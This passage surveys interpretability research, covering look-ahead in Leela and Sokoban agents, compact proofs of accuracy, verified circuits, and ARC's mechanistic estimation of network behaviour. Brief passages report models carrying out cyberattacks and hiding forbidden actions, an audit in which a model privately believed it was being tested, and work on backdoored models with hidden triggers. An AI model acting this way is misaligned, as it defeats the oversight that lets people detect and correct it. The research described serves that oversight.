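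In most of these puzzles the right move begins a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The network's separate estimate of who is winning also favoured the position after the right move in 97% of cases.

They attribute the failures to the late layers' preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they adjusted the values in one late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 72% of the dropped puzzles, so the preference for safety seems to be a major cause of the failures. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

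The network was trained to imitate the results of Leela's search program, not to solve puzzles, but nearly all its answers on the dropped puzzles were wrong by that standard too. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search program on those puzzles, it preferred the right move in 99% of them.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. The agent's design included no planning procedure and no model of what its moves would do.

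The researchers first used probes to look for concepts that a plan would require, then traced how plans formed in the agent's activations. Changing those activations also changed the agent's behaviour. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before moving, as one would expect if it used that computation to plan.

Bush and colleagues describe the procedure as strongly resembling a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. The textbook version expands states one at a time from a list, whereas a parallel version extends many partial routes at once. The evidence for the resemblance is qualitative, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans affect behaviour. Sandmann and colleagues cite later work by Taufeeque and others that also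 finds planning in Sokoban networks.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A network can also produce the results of an algorithm without containing it. The 2024 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues, concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules. For example, suppose one group of units raises the score of every answer between 80 and 89, and another raises the score of every answer that ends in 3. For 47 + 36, both groups are active, and 83 gets the highest combined score although no unit has added the numbers.

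In the paper, for instance, one unit falls under a rule for results between 4 and 6, and it raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", among others. A collection of such rules can be trusted only where the rules cover the problem well. The small network that Michaud and colleagues translated into Python had instead learned column addition, which works for numbers of any length.

Leela falls between these two cases. Sandmann and colleagues point out that it contains a working algorithm, but that heuristics sometimes override the algorithm's solutions. A language model may combine algorithms and heuristics differently. When it writes out its reasoning, the text can follow an algorithm step by step even if partial rules produce each step. The finding about arithmetic concerns what happens inside the network, so it does not rule this out.

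### When the word "search" explains something

Calling a network's procedure "search" is useful if it leads to correct predictions about what the network will do. People who use the word would correctly expect extra computation to help the Sokoban agent, and disturbing the square of a future move to affect Leela's current move. But anyone who took the word literally would also expect Leela to play every forced mate it finds, and would be wrong in thousands of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues' term, "look-ahead", implies less and fits the evidence better.

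Calling a language model's reasoning "search" can be misleading even when the model solves the problem. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was, and they describe this as running a search algorithm in text. But the amount of computation in a search depends on how many states it examines, and that number usually grows much faster than the length of the plan. One would expect a constant number of tokens per step from a model following a procedure it already has. The summaries of the model's reasoning also fit this explanation, since they describe listing the blocks above each goal block and then removing them in order. Bohnet and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out the repeated use of a fixed pattern.

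A model that follows a recipe should do worse as soon as the recipe no longer fits, even on an unfamiliar arrangement that a model that searches should be able to handle with enough time. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini still reached the goal about as often, but its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

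## Turning an account of the mechanism into a proof

When people describe a network's mechanism by saying that it looks ahead, or that it adds column by column, it is hard to tell how much of the network their account leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a strict test, using the account to prove how well the network performs. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove, without running it on every input, that it gets most of them right.

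### Cost and tightness

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a theorem, which people prove once, that this number is never too high:

for every set of weights w: C(w) ≤ the accuracy of the network with weights w.

Running C on a trained network therefore gives a proven lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. A record of the run makes up nearly all of the proof, so the proof's length is roughly the number of steps C takes. The time people spend studying the network beforehand doesn't count toward this length.

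Because the theorem covers all weights, C's bound must hold even if the account is false. C can use the account to choose which parts of the network to ignore, but it must then calculate how much those parts could reduce the network's performance. If the account is false, the bound will be low but still valid.

Two programs can prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy without an account of its mechanism. One always returns 0, which is valid but useless, and the other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of compute. Between these two, the bound rises in a straight line with the number of inputs checked, as Gross told the podcast host Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. For example, checking half the inputs of a perfect network proves an accuracy of 50%. An account is useful if it gives a better bound than this line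 with the same compute. The compute saved measures how far the account compresses the network's behaviour, and the tightness of the bound measures how faithful the account is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging such accounts, points out that this method works on accounts produced by any technique.

Gross originally wanted the proofs for their own sake, but proofs about large models turned out to be very hard to get, and the project became mainly about measuring understanding. Gross's example is an experiment in which OpenAI had one GPT model label another's neurons, and nobody could easily tell how far to trust the labels. An AI trained to produce convincing explanations might learn to produce ones that merely sound right, but it can't fake a short proof with a tight bound.

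### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer with one head and no ReLU layers. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

All of them work in much the same way. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 5, 9, 7, 8, this puts about 72% of the attention on the 9, 21% on the 8, 6% on the 7 and under 1% on the 5, so 9 gets the highest score. The hardest inputs are those like 8, 9, 8, 8, where the 9 gets only 53%. A direct path around the head also adds a little to the scores, but it hardly matters. The order of the numbers hardly matters either, since removing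 the parts of the head that depend on it left the accuracy practically unchanged.

The researchers turned this account into 102 proof strategies: brute force, one whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64), and 100 "sub-cubic" ones that need less.

The cubic proof needs only the fact that the network finds the answer by attending to a single number. Take the input 3, 9, 5, 7 and some wrong answer. Attention computes a weighted average, so, ignoring order, the sign of 9's lead over the wrong answer is the sign of a sum with one term per number, c(3) + c(9) + c(5) + c(7). The terms also depend on the last number, 7, which directs the attention. This sum equals

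½ [c(3) + c(9) + c(3) + c(7)] + ½ [c(5) + c(9) + c(5) + c(7)].

If the network answers correctly on 3, 9, 3, 7 and on 5, 9, 5, 7, both brackets are positive, so it must also answer correctly on 3, 9, 5, 7. It is therefore enough to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof assumes the worst case for their order and gives a bound of 95.3%, using about a four-millionth of the computation that brute force needs. This reduction grows quickly with longer inputs. Gross estimates that brute force for 20 numbers would take about as much computation as training GPT-4, whereas the formula for the cubic proof implies that it would need only about 25 times as much computation for 20 numbers as for four.

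Sub-cubic proofs cannot examine every combination of three numbers, so they must use more of the mechanism, in particular that attention depends on size. A number five below the largest gets about 0.2% as much attention as the largest does, so it hardly matters what the head would copy from it. For all numbers at least a chosen distance below the largest, the proof assumes the worst copying behaviour found among them, which replaces many cases with one.

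It also helps to know which parts of the network barely vary. Suppose a score is f + g, and both depend on the same number y. If y = 1, f is −10 and g is between 9 and 11. If y = 2, f is 0 and g is between −1 and 1. The score is never below −1, but a proof that minimises f and g separately gets −10 − 1 = −11, because it combines the f for one y with the g for the other. If the proof first moves the average of g for each y into f, then f is 0 in both cases and the rest of g is at least −1, so the bound is exactly −1. This rearrangement raised the accuracy bound of the basic sub-cubic proof from 35% to 70%.

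Further proofs simplify the table of attention scores, which has an entry for each pair of last number and attended number. One pattern in the table, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so the proofs can replace the table with that pattern and a bound on the error.

| Proof | What it uses about the mechanism | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
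| Brute force | nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | the head finds the answer by attending to one number | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | attention grows with the size of the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention | one pattern accounts for nearly all attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | the direct path also has a simple form | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Simplified attention, cheaper error limit | the leftovers have little structure | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

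The drop from 95% to 70% is a lot to give up for a proof that takes a sixteenth of the computation. The last three proofs save no operations with a vocabulary of 64, though they are supposed to with larger ones. Even then the saving would be limited, because Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for the copying step and had to multiply out its matrices in full. They take this as a sign that they do not fully understand how the network copies.

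The experiment supports the link between understanding and proof. The number of quantities the account leaves unexplained falls from about a billion for brute force to about 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the sub-cubic ones. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern, though this trend accounted for at most 41% of the variation. But the proofs led to no important discovery about these networks, which people had already understood by other means.

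A bound on average accuracy also gives little information about rare disasters. When Filan raised this, Gross answered that these proofs begin by dividing the inputs into cases, so one can give the dangerous cases more weight, or require no failures at all, without changing the strategy. The bounds may then become much worse.

### Small errors in the worst case

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Subtracting the main pattern from each leaves matrices that look almost random, and their product is small because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. A proof that uses little compute can't rely on this cancellation, so it has to allow for the terms all having the same sign.

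If we multiply two lists of 32 random entries, each +1 or −1, entry by entry and add up the results, the total is typically about 6 in size, but it could be 32. A product of four matrices of this width involves three such sums in a row, so the worst case is nearly 200 times as large as the typical one. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one by one and assumed the worst about how the leftover errors combine, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting accuracy bound was trivial.

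Multiplying out the matrices avoids this problem and is practical even in large networks. But most networks have ReLU layers or other nonlinear steps between the matrices. One then has to consider how each of these steps responds to every combination of errors, which soon takes almost as much work as running the network on every input.

Gross told Filan about two possible remedies. If the noise does nothing useful, further training might suppress it, and projects that Gross was advising in early 2025 were trying this. But some of what looks like noise in one calculation is useful in another, so it cannot simply be removed. Networks probably keep such signals apart by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but proving this for a particular set means comparing every pair. It might be possible to rearrange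 the network so that its directions follow a pattern from which their near-perpendicularity can be derived. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original work, is trying a different approach, which gives up the worst-case bound and estimates the error instead.

### Rearrangements and clock arithmetic

Later work showed that a failed proof can reveal a gap in an account that people believed. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that read two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had each reverse-engineered these networks but disagreed about the algorithm.

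Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. In the simplest case, the network represents the five objects as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and its hidden units correspond to pairs of these points. Let x and y be the inputs and z a possible answer. The score of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is what is left of z after undoing x and y. If z is the right answer, nothing is left, and every point stays where it is. In effect, the units lower the score of z when x⁻¹zy⁻¹ would move one point onto another, so none of them lowers the score of the right answer.

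Because of this symmetry, the proof takes little computation. In an idealised network with exactly this structure, the right answer outscores the others by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so running the network once is enough to find that margin. The program then calculates, for each pair, how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. If the difference is smaller than the margin, the real network gives the right answer for that pair.

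They trained 100 networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, and the relative speedup should grow for larger groups of rearrangements. The bound averaged 50%, but it was at least 95% for 45 networks and close to zero for roughly half.

Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the account. Some, for instance, lacked units for certain pairs of points. The 55 networks without such departures had an average bound of 92%. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the failed proofs prompted the search for departures.

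According to one of the earlier accounts, each unit treats certain groups of rearrangements alike. This is true of all the networks, but the proof Wu and colleagues built from it gave a bound of zero for every one. Its supporters had tested the account by altering parts of a network and watching how its performance changed. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network for which the account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction. A tight bound is therefore much stronger evidence for an account than such tests are, but a poor bound is weak evidence against one, because the people who wrote the proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

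Another project, by Chun Hei Yip, Gross and two others, concerned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks turn each number x into an angle θₓ around a circle. In a simplified version, a hidden unit with phase φ computes

max(0, cos(θₓ + φ) + cos(θᵧ + φ))

and adds this amount, multiplied by cos(θ_z + 2φ), to the score of each answer z. Earlier researchers had found the circles but had left the ReLU step unexplained. Yip and colleagues noticed that the units act like the thin strips that approximate the area under a curve. If there were a unit for every phase, the total score of z would be the integral over φ, which is

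(4/3) · |cos((θₓ − θᵧ)/2)| · cos(θₓ + θᵧ − θ_z).

This is largest when θ_z = θₓ + θᵧ, which is the right answer. If x and y lie on opposite sides of the clock, the middle factor is zero and this circle gives no information, but trained networks use several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. A real network has finitely many units, so a proof must also bound the difference between their sum and the integral. Wu and colleagues report that this bound can be computed in linear time.

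Gross told Filan that the methods for limiting matrix errors, which might have been specific to the largest-number task, carried over unchanged to both projects. The nonlinear steps were the hardest to compress. Both tasks are highly symmetric, though, and it isn't obvious that language is. Gross expects language to have a looser symmetry, where a model should treat synonyms alike and ignore many details.

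### A plan for language models

In March 2025, Gross was four weeks into an attempt to apply these ideas to language models. The project used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that read the internal values of all layers at once. A crosscoder describes the model's state for each piece of text as a combination of a few "features". Filan and Gross went through the planned proof:

1. Assume that the crosscoder is perfect, and calculate the model's performance from the features alone.
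2. Measure how far the features' description of the input is from the real input.
3. Bound how much this discrepancy can grow on its way through the model.

The plan is to do the third step for each feature, because doing it for every piece of text would save no work. This works if the features have separate effects that add up. Checking whether they do means testing every pair of features for interactions, which takes about one run of the model per pair.

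Gross expected the accuracy bounds to be useless unless the crosscoder had almost as many features as there were pieces of text. The aim was to find the interactions that would contribute most to the error, because those are where the crosscoder fails to explain the model. The team planned to use this first on a model trained to misbehave when given a rare trigger. At that stage they had repeated an earlier result on a small model and begun training crosscoders, but had not yet looked at any interactions.

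### Circuits with guarantees

Many researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour. They test it by fixing the values of everything outside it, which they call patching, and comparing the outputs with the whole network's on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with a verifier and offer three guarantees.

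Input robustness means the circuit's output stays within δ of the whole network's for every input in a region, such as all pictures that differ from a given one by at most ε per pixel. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to determine whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ for any input in the region.

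Researchers usually set the values outside the circuit to zero or to an average, which is somewhat arbitrary. Patching robustness guarantees that the circuit still agrees with the network on the given pictures when the outside values are set to any that the network could produce for inputs in the region. Here the joined network has two inputs, one for the circuit and one that generates the outside values.

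The third guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. The usual method is the deletion algorithm, applied to components instead of input features, but it can stop too early because it tries removing only one component at a time. Suppose a network has three parts, which compute q, p and p, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two p's cancel, so the output is q. The algorithm keeps both p's because removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both would not.

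Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass avoids this trap if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This holds if the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and combining values that the network produces for different inputs always gives a possible state of the network. The last requirement is hard to meet because the parts of a network usually depend on each other. Even then, a smaller circuit made of different components may exist. To look for one, they use a duality like the one between abductive and contrastive explanations, which gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit they had found was that size, so it was the smallest possible.

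They compared their method with ordinary sampling on four image networks, using 100 circuits for each. The circuits' components are single units for the digits and image filters for the rest.

| Images | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
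| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each. The proven circuits are all robust by construction. It matters more that most of the sampled circuits stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input, and that a few extra components were enough to prevent this. The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages remained faithful under the full range of outside values.

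Unlike compact proofs, these guarantees cover only small regions around particular pictures, and they show which components matter but not what the components compute. The circuit also doesn't reduce the computation needed for verification, since the verifier has to handle the whole network plus a copy of part of it. The method therefore can't be used on networks too large for the verifier, and Hadad and colleagues rely on verifiers continuing to improve.

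### Whether full explanation can scale

Gross is optimistic about scaling up proofs, and told Filan in 2025 that nothing so far looked like a "fundamental total obstacle". But Gross also thinks that nobody can find a reasonably short proof without understanding the network. If so, compact proofs about a large model will first require understanding most of it, a goal that leading laboratories have moved away from.

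In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of more direct use. Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people catch fewer problems by reading it. Some models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

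In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one product of the new approach, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward a description for being true, and the evidence that the descriptions are informative comes from experiments. Gross wanted to be able to grade this kind of explanation with proofs, but no such proof is available for a model of this size.

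Some researchers still pursue fuller explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports circuits simple enough to understand completely in a day's work, but adds that randomly chosen parts of the same models are much harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further, arguing that most neurons can now be understood even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, calls this a working hypothesis.

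Anthropic's decision does not show that Gross is wrong, because a goal can be achievable in principle and still be a poor use of the next 18 months. If Cammarata is right about legible neurons, they would supply the account that a compact proof starts from, but the structureless error would remain. Gross and colleagues had a good account of how their networks find the largest of four numbers, yet the proofs that needed less computation established only about 70% accuracy for networks that are almost always right.

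## Estimating behaviour where proof is out of reach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, funded the research on compact proofs and concluded from it that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, 2024). ARC wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights instead. Such an estimate can come much closer to the truth than a provable bound, but it can also be wrong.

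### The case against proof

A proof about a network has to account for every way its parts might affect one another, including ways that turn out not to matter. ARC's example is an image classifier in which an early curve detector feeds into a later one. The weights between them suggest that the later unit will also respond to curves, but proving this also requires showing that no other unit responds to the same curves and cancels the signal. A large network has too many possible interactions to check, and a proof must allow for the worst case in any that are left unchecked. This is why the bounds for the networks that find the largest of four numbers became so loose as the proofs required less computation.

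Most of these interactions are unimportant because nothing in training made them important, but it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, each digit seems to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, yet nobody has proved it. Mathematicians believe it because they know of no reason why any digit should be more common than the others.

ARC's argument is strongest for claims about a wide range of inputs. Verifiers have proved robustness for image classifiers with over 100 million parameters, but only when varying the input within the permitted range could change very little inside the network.

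### Assuming independence

ARC's alternative, a heuristic explanation, assumes there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out and treats everything else as independent. For π, this gives the estimate of one tenth. Discovering a pattern in the digits would change the estimate, whereas no new discovery can overturn a valid proof.

Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives an example in which assuming independence fails badly. A completed Sudoku grid has 81 digits, and each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Nine random digits meet this requirement with probability 9!/9⁹, or about one in a thousand. If the 27 requirements were independent, the number of valid grids would be about

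9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ ≈ 0.00003.

A single completed Sudoku shows that this estimate is wrong. A better estimate counts the ways to fill in the nine boxes correctly and treats only the rows and columns as independent, which gives 15,218. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹, far above even this more plausible-looking estimate.

The second estimate includes requirements that follow from others. Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if the top two rows each contain it once, the bottom row must as well. The same goes for columns. Removing these redundant requirements leaves 12 of the 18 and raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹. That is still more than 200 times too low, so the estimate must be missing more structure.

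For the largest-of-four networks, ARC followed the outline of the cubic proof but estimated the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting estimate was much closer to the true accuracy of 99.9% than the proved bounds were. However, it doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, as the cubic proof does with its bound of 95.3%.

### Surprise accounting

ARC uses a method called surprise accounting to measure how much an explanation leaves unexplained. The method adds the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the number of coincidences noted in it, to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once one knows the explanation. Both are in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit.

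ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. The inputs feed both an upper and a lower half, each a tree of seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of input values.

| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
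| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Noticing that the final gate is an OR therefore adds one bit for the explanation but reduces the surprise of the outputs to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits.

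The next pattern appears when one compares each connection in the upper half with its counterpart in the lower half. At the inputs, exactly one of the two always has a NOT gate. Further along, either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start with opposite signals, which is a correlation of −1. If one of two corresponding gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs stay opposite. If both are of the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. Since nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the kinds of gate, the estimate assumes that they are random, and the correlation halves at each of the three layers to −1/8. The final OR outputs FALSE only when both halves do, and the probability of this is now

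¼ × (1 − 1/8) ≈ 0.22

instead of 0.25. The remaining surprise falls by about 15 bits, but the pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and costs a bit for each, so the total hardly changes.

Finally, the lower half has an OR wherever the upper half has an AND, and vice versa. Noticing this takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (p and q)" is the same as "(not p) or (not q)", so the lower half computes the opposite of the upper half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, which completes the explanation.

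Only this last explanation is also a proof. ARC knows that there is probably no better one, because it made the circuit by choosing the upper half at random and then negating a copy. Someone with only the finished circuit could not be sure. ARC hopes to find explanations for neural networks by using gradient descent to minimise total surprise, but a search for quick improvements could easily miss the pattern of NOT gates here, because it saves only 0.08 bits, even though the final step depends on it.

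Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has judged its estimates by whether they do at least as well as random sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates why one might hope to do much better. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If one can tell from the model's weights that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

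ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always makes it possible to at least match sampling. In simplified form, its matching sampling principle is:

for every architecture there is an estimator G, such that
for every network with weights θ there is an explanation π, at most proportional in length to θ, such that
for every ε > 0, G has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, and takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.

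Averaging 1/ε² random samples has the same expected error and takes the same time. But in this version, π could contain the answer. The full version therefore divides the input into two parts, and the task is to estimate the average over one part with the other fixed at random. The fixed part can take too many values for π to list the answer for each.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this by asking what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If 60 of 100 random numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimator can start by assuming that even and odd are equally likely and that different numbers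 are independent. The 100 results then affect only those 100 numbers, so the estimate stays at almost exactly 50%.

The estimate of 50% is better than one from a sample of 100, which is typically off by about five percentage points. If the numbers behave like coin flips, 50% is off by only about 0.002 points. The Riemann hypothesis implies that even and odd balance about as well as coin flips would over long ranges.

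The same rule can give absurd answers if the explanation is missing. Suppose a network has n yes/no inputs, a rough calculation suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Without an explanation for those outputs, a mechanistic estimator must estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero. ARC replies that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short reason, and π should contain it.

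ARC's argument for the principle is that any result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs outputs TRUE 49% of the time, although independence predicts 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 samples. The cause may be that different gates share inputs, in which case π can describe the resulting correlation. Or it may be that only ten of the inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give TRUE. Then π can list the ten inputs, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations, which takes less work than sampling. The intuition is good, but these two cases do not prove the principle for every possible network.

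These explanations would not be for people to read. ARC expects that they could be as large as the network itself and just as hard to understand. If the approach works, it will provide predictions about networks but not the short, readable account of a mechanism that most interpretability researchers want.

### Passing a distribution through a random network

The best result so far concerns networks with random weights, which have no structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks with n units in each layer, with both weights and inputs drawn from normal distributions. It estimates the average output of one particular network over all inputs.

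Their method describes the values in each layer by cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is, and higher orders capture finer details. For a normal distribution, everything above the second order is zero. In a wide network, each unit adds up many weighted values, and such sums are nearly normal, so the low orders contain most of the information. The calculation has four steps:

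1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Multiply by the weights W. This step is exact. The list of means m becomes Wm, the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and higher orders follow a similar rule.
3. Apply the ReLUs. This step is approximate. If a unit's input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, for example, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Higher-order cumulants add corrections to such formulas.
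4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then multiply by the last weights and read off the means.

A very small network shows where the errors come from. Let x and y be independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, y), output = max(0, a − b).

Both a and b have a variance of 0.34, so a − b has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Treating a − b as normal gives an average output of 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because a − b is far from normal and is exactly zero a quarter of the time. The third-order cumulant is zero by symmetry, but including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.31. If the last unit instead received the sum of 100 independent differences like a − b, the normal estimate would be only about 0.05% too high.

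Wu and colleagues' main theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers. If ε is of order 1/n or smaller, their method achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so for wide enough networks their method is faster by a factor of about n. The error is averaged over random weights, so the estimate for an individual network could be worse. The theorem also requires polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof, and most of their experiments use ReLU.

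In those experiments, with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the new method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The method's error seems to grow in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of units per layer and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked, while sampling does not get worse with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the new method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

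The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also found mechanistic estimates for a few other random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports that these estimates roughly match sampling when counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas, but not when estimating the permanent of a random table of 0s and 1s, a quantity similar to the determinant.

### Rare events

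Sampling is least useful for rare events. To test their method on these, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLUs with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

If the true probability is one in 570,000, that many samples will contain no such event about 99% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. The rest of the time, the estimate will be at least 100 times too high. Always guessing zero would have a lower mean squared error than sampling. At this probability, Wu and colleagues' method had a relative error of under 30%. It outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

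One alternative used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third-order cumulant of the value before the threshold, then used the same formulas to estimate the probability. It came second, so much of the advantage over plain sampling comes from using the shape of the distribution. Calculating that shape from the weights improves the result further.

Wu and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train models on such estimates. A dangerous event may be so rare that it never occurs during ordinary training, so the model cannot learn to avoid it. As a first test, they trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising an estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

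### Trained networks

None of these guarantees applies to a trained network. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low orders will miss them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. For the inductive step, it wants to give the estimator "advice" about which structure to track, and to update this advice each time training changes the weights. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from some more structured distribution. ARC has yet to work out how to do this. In its 2026 agenda, it acknowledges that its researchers do not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and describes continued failure on simple examples as "a huge red flag".

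*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments by Hilton and Gabriel Wu on small trained language models of one to four layers. They tried to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be some rare word, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs of the model.

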